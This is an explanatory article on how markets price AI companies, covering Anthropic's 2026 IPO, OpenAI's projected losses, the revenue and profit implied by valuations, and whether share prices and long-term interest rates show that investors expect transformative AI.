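The long-term contracts should be cheaper than the capacity Anthropic rented in the third quarter, and they will raise its margin if demand keeps growing. But Anthropic must pay for most of this capacity whether or not customers want it. If compute continues to cost about half of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, spending $100 billion a year on compute would require about $200 billion in annual sales. This matches the forecast in the headline of Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Revenue would have to nearly triple from its third-quarter rate in about two years.

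### What OpenAI is spending

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It filed confidentially for a public offering on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook (2026). In a later note, PitchBook discussed the possibility that OpenAI would not list until 2027.

OpenAI projects that its operations will use $63 billion of cash in 2027. PitchBook added the cost of building data centers and estimated that the yearly shortfall would peak near $110 billion in 2028. Deutsche Bank forecast that OpenAI would lose $143 billion between 2024 and 2029, according to Daring Fireball.

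Losses on this scale raise the profit that OpenAI needs later. Suppose it sells $110 billion of new shares in 2028 to cover the shortfall, and the buyers want a return of 15 percent a year until 2036. At a price-earnings ratio of 25, the required yearly profit rises from $138 billion to about $151 billion. That is a modest increase for one bad year, but several such years would raise it much more, especially if investors had lost confidence and would buy only at a low price.

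### Anthropic's public offering

Tully wrote in October that investors expected the offering to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* argued that even at $2 trillion, Anthropic would have a lower revenue multiple than comparable AI companies. By November, AI shares were falling, and Anthropic asked for less. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

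Demand was stronger than that. On 18 November Anthropic set the price at $83 a share and increased the sale to 980 million shares, according to *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide based on the final prospectus. The company sold 956 million of them, for about $79 billion before fees, and its seven co-founders sold the rest.

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion total shares and a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so the offering covered only about 5 percent of the company.

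The buyers got little control. One special share, held by the co-founders' company, carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board, and Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' interests against the public benefit. The directors could decide that Anthropic should earn less than $156 billion even if it had the chance to earn that much.

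Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* On 23 November the economist Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, compared AI stocks to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and just looked down. He said he was less sure of this bubble than he had been of the housing bubble twenty years earlier. The shares then recovered to about 45 percent above the offering price by 4 December, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. That price values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

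On the same assumptions, Anthropic would have to earn $243 billion a year to justify the offering price and about $350 billion to justify the December price. It published no new quarterly results between the two dates. Investors may have raised their forecasts for other reasons, but the price would also have risen by about as much if they expected the same profit in 2036 and accepted a return of 11 percent a year instead of 15.

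At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit is about $10 billion a year. The December valuation is more than 200 times that, close to the ratio for Nvidia when it was valued at $1 trillion and for Cisco at its peak. Anthropic's ratio would be higher if its profit were measured after tax and staff pay in shares, which the adjusted figure leaves out.

### Two objections to these calculations

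The economist Dean Baker objected in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (November 2026) that calculations based on revenue leave out costs. He is right about revenue multiples, since a company that spends $90 to bring in $100 has the same revenue as one that spends $50, but a fifth of the profit. The required-profit formula avoids this mistake because it uses what is left after costs. But converting the required profit into required revenue depends on the profit margin. Sales would have to be $625 billion at a margin of 25 percent and more than $1 trillion at 15 percent.

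There is good reason to worry about the margin, because a company can be essential and still earn far less than the $156 billion Anthropic needed at its May price. Evans compared AI labs with mobile networks, whose data traffic grew more than 1,500-fold in fifteen years. The networks now take in about $1 trillion a year, but their shares have been flat for decades because other companies built the profitable products that run on them. He also considered the chipmaker TSMC, which has almost no competition in the most advanced chips but earned $56 billion last year, about a third of what Anthropic needed. Evans did not claim that either comparison predicts what will happen to AI.

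Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, made a different objection in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, also from November 2026. He argued that nobody can know the inputs. Estimates of what Anthropic would have to earn to be worth $965 billion do range from $78 billion to $260 billion when only one assumption is changed at a time, and nobody can find out the price-earnings ratio of 2036 in advance.

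This is a strong objection to using the formula to decide what Anthropic is worth, but a weaker one to using it to see what a buyer has to believe. Even with a required return of only 10 percent and a generous price-to-earnings ratio of 35, a price of $965 billion requires $72 billion of yearly profit after ten years, more than Berkshire Hathaway earned in 2025. At the December price, the required profit is about $160 billion under the same assumptions.

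The required profit is also an average across all possible outcomes. If Anthropic's shares have an even chance of ending up worthless, the company has to earn twice as much in the cases where it succeeds. For someone who buys at a $965 billion valuation and wants a 15 percent annual return, that means a profit of about $312 billion, more than Nvidia earns now.

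## Do these prices mean that investors expect transformative AI?

Salmon is not known to have said whether markets expect superintelligence or an AI catastrophe. The main arguments come from economists, investors and people who write about the risks of AI.

An investor can pay a very high price for an AI company without expecting transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

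### Three beliefs behind a high price

An investor could pay these prices because they think AI will be a very large software business. Under the earlier assumptions, Anthropic's price in May 2026 required about $625 billion in yearly revenue by 2036, roughly half a percent of current world output. The December price of about $2.2 trillion would require about $1.4 trillion at the same profit margin, or a little over 1 percent. Companies could spend that much on coding and customer service without AI causing an industrial revolution.

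Other investors may expect AI to transform the whole economy by doing most of the work people do now. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) attributes this view to the companies behind the boom and calls their spending a "one-way bet that superintelligence is on the imminent horizon."

An investor could also think that such a transformation is unlikely but would be so profitable that a small chance of it is worth a lot of money.

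The prices are unusual for a software boom. In *2万亿美元估值的美股AI泡沫*, 诗与星空 (2026) added up the valuations of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops AI, at the prices investors expected that October. The total was $5.2 trillion, compared with about $4.1 trillion for all 3,365 technology companies that listed in America between 1980 and 2025, valued on their first days of trading.

### A small chance of $50 trillion

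James Anderson, an early investor in Tesla and Amazon, told the Financial Times in 2024 that Nvidia had a 10 to 15 percent chance of being worth $50 trillion within a decade. It was then worth $2.9 trillion. Axios pointed out that $50 trillion was slightly more than the value of the entire S&P 500.

Such a chance is worth its probability multiplied by the discounted value of $50 trillion. With a probability of 12.5 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, that comes to about $2.4 trillion, or 83 percent of Nvidia's market value at the time. With a discount rate of 15 percent, it comes to about $1.5 trillion, just over half the market value.

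| Chance of $50 trillion | Value today at 10 percent | Value today at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1.9 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 12.5 percent | $2.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 15 percent | $2.9 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

At a 15 percent chance, the top of Anderson's range, and the lower discount rate, the possibility that Nvidia will be worth $50 trillion accounts for the whole price. Someone could have bought Nvidia at $2.9 trillion while expecting the shares to be worthless in the other 85 percent of cases. At a 12.5 percent chance, the company would have to be worth an average of only $1.45 trillion in the remaining cases, half of what the buyer paid. A price can therefore depend largely on an outcome that the buyer thinks probably won't happen.

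Small changes of opinion can also change such a price greatly. If investors lowered their estimate of the chance from 12.5 to 10 percent, Nvidia would lose about $480 billion, or 17 percent of its value, the same percentage it lost on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off.

But an investor would also value Nvidia at $2.9 trillion if they were certain it would be worth $7.5 trillion in ten years and required a 10 percent return. That investor expects Nvidia to be a very successful chip company. Anderson's forecast is much closer to a forecast of transformative AI, because at 25 times annual profit, a $50 trillion company has to earn $2 trillion a year, almost eight times what Nvidia earns now.

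### Why share prices are an ambiguous signal

AI could create enormous value without its makers keeping much of it. Before Anthropic's public offering, people discussed a potential market of $30 trillion, the value of the work worldwide that AI might one day do. *硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (陆, 2026) showed how little of this might reach Anthropic. Suppose a company pays people $100 for a task and AI cuts the cost to $60. Of the $40 saved, the customer might keep $20 as profit, a cloud company might get $5 and the maker of a specialized AI product another $5. Anthropic would get only part of the last $10, because competition would pass some of it on to customers. Governments could also tax the profits heavily, especially if AI had put many voters out of work.

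It is also hard to tell from Anthropic's share price alone whether investors fear a catastrophe, because fear of a competitor could lower the price by the same amount. If investors see a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before Anthropic pays out any money, they should pay 20 percent less for its shares, since they wouldn't live to receive the profits. They should also pay 20 percent less if they see the same chance that a rival will drive Anthropic out of business.

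Extreme success has a similar effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) notes that an extra dollar would be worth nothing to investors if everyone could already have whatever they wanted.

Shares can even fall because AI is improving. Early in 2026 some investors began to worry that AI would exceed expectations, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. That February a blog post by Citrini Research imagined a 2028 in which AI pushes unemployment above 10 percent, consumption collapses and a financial crisis follows. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported that the post briefly shook Wall Street and hurt software stocks. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), published after Salmon had left, asked whether AI would bring stunning growth or put millions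 of well-paid people out of work.

Fear can raise the price of AI shares too. A programmer who expects AI to take her job might buy them as insurance, since they should do well if that happens. She may accept a poor average return for that protection, so a high price doesn't necessarily mean that buyers are optimistic.

### The test from interest rates

Interest rates are in some ways a clearer signal than AI companies' valuations of whether investors expect transformative AI, because a government bond pays the same amount whichever company wins the AI race. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

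People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract money, so the test doesn't depend on whether investors are hopeful or frightened. A simple version of the relationship is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × yearly growth

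Here γ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. Andrews and Farboodi use a value of 2, so each extra percentage point of growth raises the real interest rate by two points. If investors became sure that growth would rise from 2 to 11 percent a year, the rate should rise by 18 points.

In 2023 real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They developed the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), with evidence from inflation-linked bonds. Comparing countries, they found higher real rates where people expected faster growth and where growth later turned out faster. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship, but those studies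 used short-term rates or other measures of inflation.

Rates have risen since then. 诗与星空 put the yield on 30-year American government bonds above 5.5 percent in autumn 2026, the highest since 2004. This is a nominal rate, so it includes expected inflation, and heavy government borrowing can also raise it. Even if investors expected no inflation, subtracting one point for impatience and dividing by two would give expected growth of only 2.25 percent a year. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe how policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have debated AI's effect on rates.

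The test is much better at detecting investors' confidence in transformative AI than their belief in a small chance of it. Suppose investors see a 12.5 percent chance that money will be worthless to them within ten years, because of either extinction or abundance. A ten-year bond would lose 12.5 percent of its value, which would raise its yield by about 1.3 percentage points. If the same chance were spread over 30 years, yields would rise by less than half a point. Inflation and government deficits can easily hide changes that small, yet a 12.5 percent chance could account for most of Nvidia's price in 2024.

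### Why good news about AI lowers rates

Andrews and Farboodi looked instead at how bond yields changed when AI companies released new models. The first version of their paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In an October 2025 opinion article, they wrote that bond investors seemed "unconvinced" that AI would bring sustained or widespread growth.

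The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. To separate good news from bad, the economists checked whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier around each release. The forecasters did so for 17 releases, and yields fell mainly around those.

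The result is fairly strong over the shorter period, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. If releases had no effect, a movement that large would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time, even allowing for the number of bonds tested. Over the longer period, 30 days on either side, the chance is about 13 percent, which is much less convincing.

In the simple model, the average release lowered expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if investors expected slower growth each time a better model came out. The total effect is also suspiciously large. Björkegren noted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that the original estimates implied that the 2023 and 2024 releases together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, from an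 average of around 4.25 percent.

The main objection to the interest-rate test is that transformative AI could lower rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI automates most human labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The owners of AI get rich, but the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to have less to spend, so they save more and buy safe bonds, which pushes rates down.

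In the same model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. At a discount rate of 20 percent, Anderson's 12.5 percent chance of $50 trillion would be worth only about $1 trillion. Investors could therefore expect transformative AI while interest rates stayed low and share prices looked fairly ordinary.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. Faster growth would bring the American government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower yield.

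Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that their data can't show which of these explanations is right. Low interest rates are still decent evidence that investors aren't confident of very fast, widely shared growth. They are much weaker evidence on whether investors expect growth whose gains would go mainly to shareholders.

### From Nvidia's price to AI revenue

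In *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, posted on the same forum, Todd (2024) argued that the prices of AI companies were more useful than interest rates because they were more directly related to AI. From Nvidia's share price in May 2024, he estimated that investors expected about $180 billion of yearly revenue by 2027.

Nvidia's customers have to earn that money back. If they spend $100 billion on chips that last four years, the chips must bring in at least $25 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, other equipment and a profit. This gives a minimum for AI software revenue. Todd then assumed the software would be worth several times its price to its users, which is how he reached trillions of dollars of value.

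This last step is the weakest, because nobody can observe what users would have been willing to pay. Even so, a few trillion dollars is only a couple of percent of the world economy. That amount is consistent with the belief that AI will be a large software business, and doesn't require AI to automate most jobs.

Nvidia's revenue reached a yearly rate of $463 billion in the quarter to October 2026, more than two and a half times Todd's figure of $180 billion for 2027. If he read the price correctly, investors had expected too little revenue. But his figure was an average, so investors could have expected a 90 percent chance of $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of $900 billion.

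### Musk's offer for control of OpenAI

On 10 February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that he answered only "no" when asked at a conference the next day whether OpenAI was for sale.

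OpenAI wanted to become an ordinary for-profit company, so it had to put a price on what its nonprofit would give up and compensate it. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* recounted press reports that had put the nonprofit's likely share at $37.5 billion and later at about $30 billion. Musk's offer of $97.4 billion was more than 60 percent of the whole company's valuation in late 2024, according to *Musk Complicates OpenAI’s Plan*. But Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing to stop the conversion. A high bid could make the conversion more expensive even if the bid failed, so his offer is poor evidence of what he thought control was worth.

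Buyers usually pay 20 to 30 percent extra for control of a company, and sometimes as much as 70 percent. OpenAI was discussing a valuation of up to $300 billion at the time, so Obsolete estimated that control could be worth $60 billion to $210 billion.

That rule comes from ordinary companies, where a new owner hopes to raise profits. OpenAI's nonprofit could decide what the company did with human-level AI. It was also entitled to all profits above the limits on investors' returns, which were as high as 100 times their investment. Michael Dorff, a law specialist at UCLA, told Obsolete that if such AI was five years away, control might be worth "almost infinite amounts of money." Encode, an advocacy group, argued in a court filing that control was a "priceless" charitable asset that nobody should sell.

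Anderson's kind of calculation shows why the estimates differed so much. Suppose the nonprofit's rights would be worth $10 trillion in ten years if OpenAI built human-level AI, and nothing otherwise. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a price of $30 billion implies about a 1 percent chance that OpenAI succeeds, and Musk's $97.4 billion implies about 4 percent. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to choose between the two prices.

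When OpenAI completed its conversion in October 2025, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company, worth roughly $130 billion at that month's valuation, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors.
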